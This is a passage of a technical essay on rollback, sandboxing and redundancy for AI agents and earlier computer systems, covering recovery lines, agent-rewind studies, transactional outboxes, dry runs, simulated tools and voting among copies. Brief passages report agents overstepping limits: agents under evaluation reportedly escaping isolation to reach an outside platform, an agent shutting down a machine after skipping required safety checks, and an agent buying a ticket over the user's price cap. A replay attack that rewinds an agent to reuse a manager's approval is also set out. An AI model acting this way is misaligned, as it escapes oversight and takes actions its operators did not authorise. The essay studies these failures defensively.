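Recovery blocks were designed for processes that run in isolation. Randell (2025) recalls in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* that the 1975 paper also described what goes wrong when processes communicate, and named it the domino effect.

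If process A returns to a time before it sent B a message, B has received something that A, in its restored state, never sent. B then has to return to a time before it received the message. That may undo B's sending of a message to A, in which case A has to go back further.

Suppose A saves its state at 10:00, 10:20 and 10:40, and B saves at 10:00, 10:10 and 10:30. They take turns sending each other a message every ten minutes, starting with A at 10:05. At 10:50 A detects an error that has just occurred.

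| Rollback | Message it cancels | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A returns to 10:40 | A to B at 10:45 | B must go back before 10:45 |
| B returns to 10:30 | B to A at 10:35 | A must go back before 10:35 |
| A returns to 10:20 | A to B at 10:25 | B must go back before 10:25 |
| B returns to 10:10 | B to A at 10:15 | A must go back before 10:15 |
| A returns to 10:00 | A to B at 10:05 | B must go back before 10:05 |
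| B returns to 10:00 | None | Both are back at the start |

A and B had saved four checkpoints between them after the start, and none of them helped. If both had saved at 10:40 with no message in transit, they would have lost ten minutes instead of fifty. Engineers call such a consistent set of checkpoints a recovery line. Randell's solution was the "conversation", in which processes save their states on entry, exchange messages only with each other, and leave together once all of them have passed their tests, so the faster processes have to wait for the slowest.

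### Output that cannot be recalled

A recovery line works only if everyone who received a message can also return to an earlier state, which customers, banks and other companies cannot do. Suppose a cash machine pays out $100 and crashes before it records the withdrawal. When it restarts from its last checkpoint, the account still shows the $100, but the customer has left with the money. Restoring a system does not undo what it has already sent out, which is known as the output commit problem.

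The standard solution is to delay an output until the system has safely stored what it needs to reconstruct the state that produced that output. A cash machine, for example, records a withdrawal before dispensing the cash. If it crashes after recording the withdrawal, the log alone doesn't show whether the cash came out, so the machine needs another record, such as a count of the notes left inside.

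This keeps the records consistent with what happened, but it does not correct a wrong output. Correcting one requires a delay long enough for someone to notice the error. The retailer's one-day hold on refunds provides that delay. During the hold, the money is still inside the system, so the retailer can cancel the refund as if the agent had never issued it.

### Old programs and new data

Restoring the previous version of a program can fail even if that version worked before. Sandeep Pokkunuri, an engineer at Amazon, writes that the most common obstacle is a change in how programs store or exchange data. For example, if a new version compresses the files it saves, the old version can't read them.

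Some changes that look trivial can disrupt a rollback. Suppose two servers send each other a signal every five seconds and close the connection if none arrives in time. If a new version changes the interval to ten seconds, servers running the old version will keep disconnecting from servers running the new one during both the release and any rollback.

Amazon handles such changes with a two-phase deployment. Pokkunuri gives the example of a service that needs to switch its stored data from one text format, XML, to another, JSON.

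| Version | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| V1, the original | XML | XML |
| V2, "Prepare" | XML and JSON | XML |
| V3, "Activate" | XML and JSON | JSON |

Rolling back from V2 to V1 is safe because no JSON exists yet, and rolling back from V3 to V2 is safe because V2 can read both formats. Although each phase is reversible by itself, rolling back from V3 to V1 is not safe once V3 has written some JSON, because V1 can't read it.

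Amazon therefore checks that every server has V2 before it begins the second phase, and it usually waits a few days between the phases. If a fault in V2 takes longer than that to appear, Amazon cannot safely return to V1 until it has gone back to V2 and converted every JSON record to XML. Before it can stop supporting XML, it must convert every remaining XML record to JSON.

Two phases protect the data's format but not its content. If V3 calculates refunds incorrectly and saves them in JSON, V2 will read the wrong amounts without difficulty.

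Before a release, Amazon engineers test the rollback in a copy of the live environment with simulated traffic. They install the new version on about half the servers, then on all of them, and then roll it back the same way. An earlier test environment had only one server for each service, so old and new versions never ran side by side, and the tests missed a fault that later caused errors in the live system. An untested rollback can add to the harm, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

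### Rewinding an agent

Few designs for AI agents include rollback. *Always-On Agents* includes 27 works with rollback, compared with 269 on retrieving stored information. Those 27 works cover three different abilities: correcting the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, save two things together at every step: the files in the agent's workspace and its context, which is the record of messages and tool results that it works from. When the agent decides that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier step to return to and writes a note about what went wrong. The note survives the rewind. They tested this on 82 long engineering tasks with the model GPT-5.4, and also tried leaving out each part:

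| What the agent gets back | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it carries on from where it is | 62.2% |
| Files, context and a note | 87.8% |
| Context and a note, but not the files | 43.9% |
| Files and a note, but not the context | 65.9% |
| Files and context, but no note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than never rewinding. The agent's context returned to a point before it had made its changes, but the changes were still in the files, so the two were inconsistent, like the two processes in the domino effect. Leaving out the note was also worse than never rewinding, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

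These tasks made failures easy to detect because each time the agent submitted its work, it was shown the first requirement it had failed. Zhuang and colleagues also built the tasks themselves. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark from another team, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind restores only the workspace, so it cannot undo a network request or a change to an outside service.

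In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) rely less on the agent to notice trouble. A separate reviewer also checks its progress periodically, and more often if things seem to be going badly. When the agent has to go back, the system picks the latest checkpoint that removes the cause of the problem. The system also controls what the agent remembers afterward. If an agent finds a key in a drawer, takes it, and later rewinds to before it opened the drawer, it should remember where the key is but not believe it still has it. This method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives tested.

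### Undo on a live system

Workspace files are relatively easy to restore because nobody else depends on them. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built agents that repair failing cloud services, where a bad repair can make an outage worse. STRATUS scores the severity of a failure as a weighted sum of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. It records the state before each attempted repair and then runs up to 20 commands. If the score is higher afterwards, an undo agent restores the earlier state by reversing the commands, starting with the newest. Otherwise, the repair stays.

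The STRATUS paper proves that severity, measured between repair attempts, never rises above its starting level. The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that every undo is exact. To make the second assumption more realistic, STRATUS rejects commands that have no undo and moves files to a backup disk instead of deleting them. Severity can still rise while a bad repair is running, and customers experience the effects. The severity score also misses damage that triggers no alert, such as silently corrupted records.

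STRATUS, using GPT-4o, solved 9 of 13 repair problems when it could undo a failed attempt and retry. It solved 3 when it could retry but not undo, so that each new attempt started with the changes left by the last one, and 2 when it had only one attempt. The difference is large, but it comes from few problems and an old model. A stronger model might get more repairs right the first time and need to undo less often. A later review, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), recommends rollback for agents but cites only STRATUS in support.

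### Holding actions back

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's whole task like a database transaction. The agent edits a shadow copy of its files, and its emails and other outside actions wait in an outbox. When the task ends, Cordon checks everything together and either commits it all or discards it. Like Muruaga's ban on certain combinations of actions, this final check can catch problems that no single step reveals, such as a password that reaches a chat channel in a log summary.

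In 45 tasks with risks of this kind, an ordinary agent broke the rules every time. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 violations before commit, and Cordon stopped all 45. The team built these tasks to test the weakness Cordon addresses, so the result shows the design works as intended but not how often it would help in everyday use. Mean task time rose from 26 to 31 seconds when a person approved every risky task.

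They also compared rollback methods in 15 trials where an agent had damaged its workspace. Two standard undo commands in Git left a median of 73 differences from the original state, and the work could not resume in any trial. Adding a command that removes leftover files fixed 12 of the 15. The other three failed because Git had not restored file permissions. Cordon left no differences, and work resumed in all 15.

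The three systems would treat the same actions quite differently:

| System | Edited file | Changed server setting | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind | Restores it if it is in the workspace | Cannot restore it | Cannot recall it |
| STRATUS | Reverses the edit | Reverses the change | Should refuse to send it, since it has no undo |
| Cordon | Discards the shadow copy | Discards the change if it supports that type of setting | Holds it until the whole task passes |

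An outbox is less useful when the agent needs an answer before it can continue. The travel site, for example, needs a confirmed flight before it can book the right nights. Once Cordon has released an action, it can only help people trace the effect and compensate for it.

### Paying twice after a restore

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint can also cause a new error, because the agent loses its record of what it has done since. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends Bob $500 and then crashes. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment, so the agent pays him again.

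A unique reference should prevent this, as it does for hotel bookings, but only if the second request carries the same reference as the first. The protection was designed for programs that repeat a request exactly, and a language model may write the request differently the second time. This variability can help an agent find a better solution on its second try, but in the example the agent makes up a new reference, so the bank treats the request as a new payment.

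Zheng and colleagues tested this with a coding agent and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one. They also collected reports of repeated actions and similar problems from users of 12 agent frameworks, the software developers use to build agents. None of the frameworks guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once.

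A restore can also bring back permissions that have already been used. Suppose an agent deletes one customer's data after a manager approves it. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. This attack worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine. It failed when the server kept its own list of used approvals, because rewinding the agent did not change that list.

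The proposed solution, ACRFence, also keeps its record outside the agent. It logs every irreversible action, and after a restore, a second AI model compares each new request with the log. If the agent is repeating an earlier payment, ACRFence returns the bank's original reply without paying again. If the amount or recipient is different, it blocks the request until someone confirms that the change is deliberate. Zheng and colleagues have not built it, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or be tricked. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) formally specifies how a restored agent should behave, tests five frameworks against that specification, and provides a working repair.

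Ordinary code could prevent some of these duplicates without a second model. If the retailer's software builds each payment reference from the order number, the agent cannot invent a new one, and the bank will recognise a repeated refund however the agent words its request. For Bob's $500, the software would need a similar identifier, such as an invoice number, to distinguish a repeated payment from a second one that the user wanted.

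## Sandboxing: trying an action before it takes effect

Rollback repairs a system after an action has taken effect, which is too late for an email that someone has read. A sandbox lets the action run first in an isolated environment. People use "sandbox" for both confinement, which limits what a program can affect while it runs, and prediction, which shows what an action would do if it ran for real. Either can occur without the other, as with a locked virtual machine whose activity nobody examines, or a forecast of how a repair would affect other servers.

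### Confinement

Operating systems use confinement to keep one faulty part from bringing down the rest. *Securing Monolithic Kernels using Compartmentalization* (Lim, Eyers and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a sandbox, which restricts what can flow out of an untrusted component, such as which outside memory it may change, from a "safebox", which restricts what can flow into a trusted one. If a faulty Wi-Fi driver crashes inside a sandbox, the computer keeps running, but the Wi-Fi stays off until something reloads the driver, and automatic recovery requires a separate mechanism.

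Isolation can fail, as the evaluator METR reported after OpenAI agents under evaluation in July 2026 reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Confinement also does not prevent a wrong action that the rules allow. Microsoft told an agent that manages cloud servers to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent shut the machine down anyway, because doing so had been safe in a similar situation earlier. It had valid authority to shut the machine down, so tighter isolation would not have prevented the error.

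### Unreliable calculations inside a reliable program

Confinement can be enough if a reliable program can check whatever comes out of the sandbox. Bridges, Ferreira and colleagues (2018), in *Fault-tolerant linear solvers via selective reliability*, designed such a system for supercomputers, where protecting every calculation against hardware faults uses a lot of energy. Many large simulations spend most of their time solving equations of the form Ax = b, where A is a table of known coefficients, b is a list of known values and x is the unknowns. The system does most of this work in an unreliable sandbox, which guarantees only that it will return something within a fixed time, even if the answer is completely wrong.

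To solve Ax = b, a reliable outer program keeps correct copies of A and b. It measures the error in its current answer, x, by the residual, b − Ax, which is zero when the answer is exact. It gets a correction from the sandbox, then calculates how much of that correction to add to make the residual as small as possible.

Suppose the equations are u + v = 10 and u − v = 2, whose solution is u = 6 and v = 4. With a starting guess of zero, the residual is (10, 2), with length 10.2. A fault makes the sandbox return the correction (0, 4,000). The outer program calculates that the best multiple of this correction is one thousandth, so it adds (0, 4), and the residual shrinks to (6, 6), with length 8.5. A correct reply on the next round completes the solution. The outer program can give a useless correction a weight of zero, so a wrong reply wastes time but does not make the answer worse.

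Bridges and colleagues simulated faults in one sandboxed operation, multiplication by A. Their method often reached the right answer even when most of those multiplications were faulty, while the standard methods they tried were much slower or never reached it. In the rare cases where the method cannot make progress, it stops and reports failure. If the outer program's copy of A is wrong, however, the program will solve the wrong equations and still find a small residual.

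This works because checking a solution takes one multiplication, while finding it takes many. The retailer has no formula for checking whether a refund is right, so someone has to judge the result of a trial.

### Run, inspect, approve, commit

Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, built a system for coding agents that puts this judgement at the end of the trial:

1. Run. The agent gets a shadow copy of the project, where it can edit files and run tests without asking anyone.
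2. Inspect. The system compares the shadow copy with the original and lists the differences.
3. Approve. A person accepts or rejects the changes, or has granted permission in advance for a limited time.
4. Commit. The system writes the accepted changes to the real project.

The copy of the project takes little time or space to make because it shares its contents with the original until the agent changes something, a technique called copy-on-write. On a Mac, copying a project of 1,000 files took 6.3 milliseconds.

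Asking only at commit greatly reduces the number of requests. In the logs of 52 real coding sessions, asking before every change would have interrupted 53% of the agent's tool calls, compared with about 1% under Zhao's system. However, each request covers a whole task, and Zhao counted the requests but did not test how well people answered them.

How well reviewers can judge changes depends partly on how the software displays them. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a system that shows which lines changed in a text file, which cells in a spreadsheet and which slides in a presentation. If an agent alters one formula among 10,000 cells, a reviewer can find it in a list of changed cells, but a notice that "budget.xlsx" has changed is little help. Some changes also do more after commit than their text suggests. A build script looks like any other file, but it may later run on the developer's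 machine with far more access than the agent had. Zhao's system therefore applies an extra guard to such files at commit.

Inspection also misses anything the workspace does not track. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) points out that Claude Code's snapshots of individual files cannot capture changes made by shell commands, such as installing a package. Git can give each agent its own working copy of a project, but *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) notes that this method duplicates every file and suits text better than large binary files. The system in *TClone* (2026) copies an entire desktop, including running programs and open windows, while the user keeps working in the original. An email sent from the copied desktop still reaches a real person unless something blocks it or, like Cordon's outbox, holds it back.

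### Dry runs

In a dry run, a program reports what it would change without changing it. CloudFormation, an AWS tool, sets up servers and databases from a written template. AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* explains that before an update, a user can create a "change set", view it and then decide whether to execute it. This preview can show, for example, that a small edit to the template would delete a database and create a new one.

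A dry run cannot show results that depend on steps it skips. AWS warns that an update can still fail because of conditions at run time. Some values are also unknown until the update runs, and the preview labels these "Dynamic evaluations", according to AWS's *Example change sets for CloudFormation stacks*. Ansible's *Validating tasks*, the manual page for another tool that configures servers, describes its dry run as "just a simulation". If one step depends on the result of an earlier step, the dry run gives no output for the later step. Parts of the tool that do not support dry runs report nothing, so a user could mistake the missing output for a prediction of no change.

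### Staging environments

A staging environment is a separate copy of a live system where engineers can run a change for real, usually with artificial traffic. It can reveal failures that a dry run misses, but only if the copy resembles the live system in the respects that matter.

Amazon found that two of its test environments missed faults that appeared only when old and new versions ran side by side. One environment had a single server for each service. The other had several, but engineers updated them all at once to save time. For example, changing the signal interval from five seconds to ten would cause no trouble if every server switched at the same moment, but could cause a fault while some servers still used the old interval.

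Amazon now runs several servers for each service in its test environments and updates them the same way as the live ones. If a change involves several services, engineers update those services in the same order in the test and live environments. Each stage of the test lasts long enough for every background job to run at least once.

The test environment still has less traffic than the live one, so it can reveal faults that depend on mixed versions but may miss faults that depend on load. It is hard to know in advance which differences between the environments matter, and Amazon found these two differences only after errors had reached the live system. Real customers will also do things that no test traffic includes, which is one reason to follow testing with a staged release.

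### Emulated tools

Building a realistic copy of a bank or a hospital's records takes a lot of work. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoided this by using a language model to simulate the tools. When an agent asked to transfer money, the model generated a plausible reply, and no bank was involved. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which used ToolEmu to test whether agents would quit dangerous tasks, describes 144 test cases covering 36 sets of tools and nine types of risk.

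ToolEmu has a false-positive rate of 31.2%, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), so some of the dangers it finds are not real. Less realistic simulations may also miss dangers. The same analysis found that unsafe behaviour is consistently more common in tests with realistic environments than in less realistic tests of similar risks, although the tests may differ in other ways.

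Later simulators cover more tools and are harder to tell from the real thing. *CM2* (2026) lists several, including a small specialised model that imitates more than 20,000 tools. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a simulator for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. An AI judge compared simulated runs with real ones and had to pick which was real. Random guessing would pick the simulation half the time. The judge picked it 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% after the simulator was given extra information, such as a database of past tool calls and their replies.

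A simulated tool can give a convincing reply and still be wrong about what an action changes. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a tool's code, the current state of its data and a command, and asked them to predict the tool's reply and the new state. The models got the state right at least 99% of the time when the command changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. For four of the models, when a command made three or more changes and the predicted state was wrong, the reply was still exactly right in 50% to 64% of cases. An agent tested in such a simulator might read that it had cancelled an order while the simulated warehouse was still packing it.

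The scores probably understate somewhat what language models can do, because a prediction counted as wrong if any detail differed, including times that nobody could know without running the code. The main tests also used the models without extended reasoning, and stronger models have appeared since. The gap is still a serious problem, because the actions that most need a trial are the ones that change something. A simulator doesn't have to rely on a language model to track the state. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), the simulated tools update a record in the computer's memory and never contact a real service.

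### GuardedAct: simulating a repair

GuardedAct, the design for agents that repair failing servers, predicts the side effects of each repair on a simulated copy of the services. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* describes the copy as a set of simple stand-ins, one for each service, connected like the real ones. The stand-ins replay the last five minutes of measurements. GuardedAct applies a proposed repair to one stand-in and follows the effects on the others for 60 simulated seconds.

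It then calculates the blast radius B of the action a:

B(a) = sum of w(s) × p(s | a), over every service s within three links of the target

Here w(s) is the service's share of traffic, from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the fraction of the simulated minute that the service spends degraded. A service counts as degraded if its slowest 1% of requests take over 50% longer than before or its error rate rises by more than 5 percentage points.

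Suppose the agent proposes restarting a server, which would affect two services. One has a weight of 1.0 and would be degraded for 30 of the 60 seconds, and the other has a weight of 0.5 and would be degraded for 12. The blast radius is 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The restart has a reversibility of 0.10. If the largest blast radius among the candidate repairs is 1.0, the restart scores 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46. This is below the threshold of 0.6, so a person makes the decision.

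The score only compares candidate repairs with one another. If the agent proposes a single repair, that repair has the largest blast radius, and its score equals its reversibility regardless of the simulation's result. Every type of repair except a configuration rollback would then go to a person.

The evaluation used one test application, a small social network with 30 running components. The researchers introduced five kinds of fault, such as a memory leak and a slow network, and ran 100 trials of each, for a total of 500. They compared GuardedAct with three alternatives:

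| | AI model acts directly | Fixed rules | AI model limited to five types of repair, no sandbox | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Collateral damage: healthy services that the repair degraded | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Mean time to recover | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Successful rollbacks after a failed health check | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
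| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

Collateral damage fell by 80%, from 25.6% to 5.2%, and the simulation added only about 8 seconds per action. But the third method, which has no sandbox and limits the AI model to five types of repair, achieved more than half of that reduction. The sandbox can account for at most the remaining drop, from 14.2% to 5.2%.

Even that comparison favors GuardedAct, because it sent 35% of its actions to people and the alternatives had no human help. If people had taken over a random 35% of the third method's actions without causing damage, its collateral damage would have fallen from 14.2% to about 9.2%. If they had taken over the riskiest 35%, it would have fallen further, perhaps as far as GuardedAct's 5.2%.

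Tests with other thresholds also suggest that human review matters a lot. With a threshold low enough to send only 5% of actions to people, the harm rate was 12%. This is close to the 14.2% collateral damage rate without a sandbox, though the two may not be exactly the same measure. With 80% of actions sent to people, harm fell below 2%, but the recovery rate also fell, to 65%. The simulation may still be useful for choosing which actions people should see. A fairer test would give every method the same amount of human help.

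The testbed is also small. Repeating each fault 100 times reduces the effect of chance but provides little evidence about other applications or faults. The simulation also needs a complete map of the connections between services, because it will miss any damage that spreads through an unmapped connection. If the original diagnosis is wrong about which service is at fault, a repair to the wrong service may look safe in the simulation and run automatically without fixing the problem.

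### When the real state changes after the trial

A trial shows what an action would do to the system as it was at that moment. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes how agents that use tools can go wrong when something they checked in one step changes before they rely on it in a later one. Suppose a trial run of the retailer's agent shows a correct refund of $40. While the refund waits for approval, the customer calls and an employee pays the $40. If someone then approves the agent's refund, the customer gets the money twice, even though the trial was accurate when it ran.

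If changes come at random, once every m seconds on average, the chance of at least one during a gap of g seconds is:

1 − e^(−g/m)

If a price changes once a minute on average, it has a 15% chance of changing in a 10-second gap between the trial and the purchase. If a person takes ten minutes to approve the purchase, the price will almost certainly change. Human approval can therefore make a trial less reliable, unless the system checks again after the approval.

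Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten agents that use web browsers. In one case, the user wanted a ticket only if it cost $600 or less. The agent saw a price of $500, but the price rose to $700 while it was planning its next step, and it bought the ticket anyway. All ten agents failed this test. Jiang and colleagues then tried two remedies on one of the agents. A warning that pages can change made no measurable difference. Software that checked for changes immediately before each action, and stopped the agent if it found any, cut the cases with an error from 14 out of 14 to none. About 0.13 seconds still passed between the check and the action, in which a price that changes once a minute has a 0.2% chance of changing. The check can also stop an agent for a harmless reason, such as a new advertisement.

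Terraform, a tool similar to CloudFormation, will not apply a saved plan that is out of date. Each saved plan contains the serial number of the system record it was based on. *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on the forum of Terraform's maker, explains that this number rises whenever Terraform saves a new version of the record. Before applying a plan, Terraform compares the plan's number with the latest one and stops if they differ. A change that someone makes by hand in the live system does not raise the number, so this check does not detect it.

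Another approach is to prevent changes during the trial. Wang and Zheng let several agents try different solutions in separate copies while the original stays read-only. Once the first agent commits its solution, the other copies become invalid because they are based on an old state. This avoids conflicts but is practical only if everyone else can wait. A travel-booking agent, for example, cannot freeze an airline's prices during a trial.

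Zhao's system lets other people keep working and merges their changes with the agent's at commit. Changes to different lines can still be incompatible. For example, an agent might rename a function while a colleague adds code that uses the old name. To catch such conflicts, Zhao's system can rerun the project's tests on the merged version before it commits. It caught all 10 conflicts of this kind in Zhao's tests, as well as all 10 in which two agents had changed the same lines. A conflict that no test covers would still get through.

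The most reliable remedy is to combine the check and the action in a single step. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers let an agent attach a condition to an action, such as a maximum price, and carry out the action only if the condition still holds. The retailer can already do this in its database, with a command that records a refund only if nobody has refunded the order. If an employee has already refunded it, the command fails and the agent has to look at the order again.

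## Redundancy: when a second copy helps

A database command that records a refund only once prevents a double payment, but it will still record a refund of the wrong amount. Catching or correcting a wrong amount takes a second source for the right one. Redundancy can provide one, through extra parts, copies or information that the system doesn't need when everything works. It comes in several forms, and each protects against different faults:

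| Form | Example at the retailer | What it handles | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | A second server takes over when the first crashes | The loss of a part | Wrong answers from a part that is still running |
| Voting among copies | Three servers run the same program and the majority amount wins | A hardware glitch in one server | A bug in the program |
| Diverse designs | Three separately written programs vote | A bug in one program | A mistake that the programmers share |
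| Independent check | Ordinary code compares each refund with the customer's receipt | Refunds that contradict the receipt | Wrong refunds that the rule allows |

### Masking an error or stopping

When copies disagree, a system can carry on with the majority's answer, which engineers call masking the error, or it can stop in a safe state. Stopping takes fewer copies, because a disagreement between two is enough to show that at least one is wrong, and the system can stop without identifying which.

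Knight and Leveson describe two systems that compare the outputs of two different programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). On the Airbus A310, the programs control the flaps and slats, which are movable surfaces on the wings. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay and the crew can land using backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, Sweden, signals turned red when the two programs disagreed.

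A red signal delays trains but is safe, whereas an aircraft's main flight controls cannot safely stop in mid-air, so they have to mask errors. An automatic landing system on an airliner typically has to keep working after any single failure, and electronic flight controls after two (Hitt and Mulcare, *Fault-Tolerant Avionics*, 2001).

Torres-Pomales gives the minimum number of copies for each case:

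| A faulty copy | The system must | Copies for one faulty copy | Copies for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls silent | Keep working | 2 | 3 |
| Gives wrong answers | Stop safely | 2 | 4 |
| Gives wrong answers | Keep working | 3 | 5 |

A system that takes a majority vote among its copies needs four of them to stop safely when two are faulty. If it had only three, the two faulty copies could agree and outvote the good one. With four, the worst result is a tie, which makes the system stop.

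Stopping when the two copies disagree also delays some requests. If each copy independently gives a wrong answer to 1% of requests, the pair will stop on about 2% of them. The retailer can accept that delay because a person can settle a disputed refund the next morning.

### Two out of three

Suppose three copies each fail on a given request with probability p, independently of one another, and the system needs two right answers. The vote fails in either of two cases. Exactly two copies can fail, which has a probability of 3p²(1 − p) because there are three possible pairs, or all three can fail, which has a probability of p³. Adding these gives:

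3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 0.01, the vote fails with a probability of about 0.0003, or once in 3,400 requests instead of once in 100. This assumes the vote counter never fails. If the counter fails once in 10,000 requests, it adds another 0.0001 to the probability of failure.

A majority vote among three copies is wrong more often than a single copy if each copy is usually wrong. If each copy independently fails 60% of the time, the vote fails 65% of the time. This matters for equipment that nobody repairs, because each part is more likely to have failed as time passes. If parts fail at a constant rate, three of them with a vote are more reliable than one at first, but less reliable after about 70% of a part's average lifetime.

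Now suppose that a tenth of each copy's failures come from something that affects all three at once, such as a bug in the program they all run. This is a common-cause failure, the loss of several supposedly separate protections through one shared cause. Its probability is 0.001. Each copy also fails separately with probability 0.009, for which the formula gives 0.00024. The total is about 0.0012, four times the figure for independent failures.

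| Copies | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 |

Extra copies can never bring the last column below 0.001. Reducing the shared part from a tenth of failures to a hundredth would lower the figure for three copies to about 0.0004, which extra copies alone could not achieve. Hitt and Mulcare describe common-mode failures, which are similar to these shared failures, as the dominant threat in safety-critical systems, ahead of physical hardware faults.

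### Why a live replica is not a backup

A live replica is a second copy of a database that receives every change within seconds. If the main disk fails, the replica can take over with almost no data lost. But it carries out every valid command, including a mistaken deletion.

Suppose the retailer's agent deletes 40,000 customer records at 14:00. A minute later they are gone from the replica too. If the retailer has three replicas, all three agree that the customers don't exist, so a vote would confirm the error. A backup is a saved copy that later changes do not reach, so it protects against different faults:

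| What happens at 14:00 | Live replica | Backup from midnight |
|---|---|---|
| The main disk fails | Loses a few seconds of changes | Loses 14 hours of changes |
| The agent deletes records | Loses the records | Still has the records as they were at midnight |

The retailer therefore needs both. A compromise is a delayed replica, which applies each change, for example, an hour late. It helps only if someone notices the deletion within that hour. The copy GitLab restored from was useful because nothing had updated it since it was made six hours earlier.

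### Ariane 5

Identical copies of a program have the same bugs, just as a deletion in one replica is copied to the others. The European rocket Ariane 5 had two inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and movement. One was active and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over. Both failed on the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

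The two units had identical hardware and software, and the software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One calculation converted a number related to horizontal speed into a smaller format. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds into the flight the number became too large for the format. The standby unit shut down, and the active unit, running the same code on practically the same input, shut down a moment later. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to an extreme position. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

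The calculation was there so that Ariane 4 could restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which had happened once, in 1989. It had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the computer and partly because they believed the values could never get high enough to cause an error.

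The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. This makes sense for a random hardware fault, because the other unit is probably healthy. But this fault was in the software, so the rule shut down both units when neither had anything physically wrong with it, which was not safe for the rocket. The board thought the units could have kept sending their best estimates, and ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes a rule that no sensor may stop sending such estimates.

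A third identical unit would have failed in the same way. A unit with separately written software might have survived, but the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the specification for these units, so a second team would have lacked the same information.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system takes a majority vote, in the hope that different programmers will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

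Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence problem. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran each one on a million more and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

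Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 tests with joint failures. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent.

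One shared fault involved the angle formed by three points on a straight line, which is either zero or 180 degrees depending on the point from which it is measured. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Shared faults generally involved programs from both universities, so distance between the teams did not prevent them.

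Programs that share a mistake don't always fail on the same tests. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong results when rounding mattered. Each failed between 71 and 206 tests because of this, but only eight tests made more than one of them fail.

### The dispute

Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped develop N-version programming at UCLA and later co-wrote the taxonomy of faults and errors, objected to the experiment along with several former students. They argued that it had measured casual classroom programming and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson responded around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

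Knight and Leveson defended the quality of their programs by pointing out that they failed on 0.07% of tests on average, compared with 27% in one of the UCLA studies, though they conceded that the 100 tests in that study may have been unusually hard. The critics also cited a later UCLA experiment in which six programs had very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that this experiment had counted faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ. The experiment's 64-page specification also dictated many of the algorithms, so the programs had less room to differ.

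Knight and Leveson and their critics also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority makes similar errors, because without a majority there is no output. Knight and Leveson answered that by this standard, a program that always stops is perfectly reliable. Joseph's definition suits railway signals, where stopping is safe, but voting is usually meant to keep a service running.

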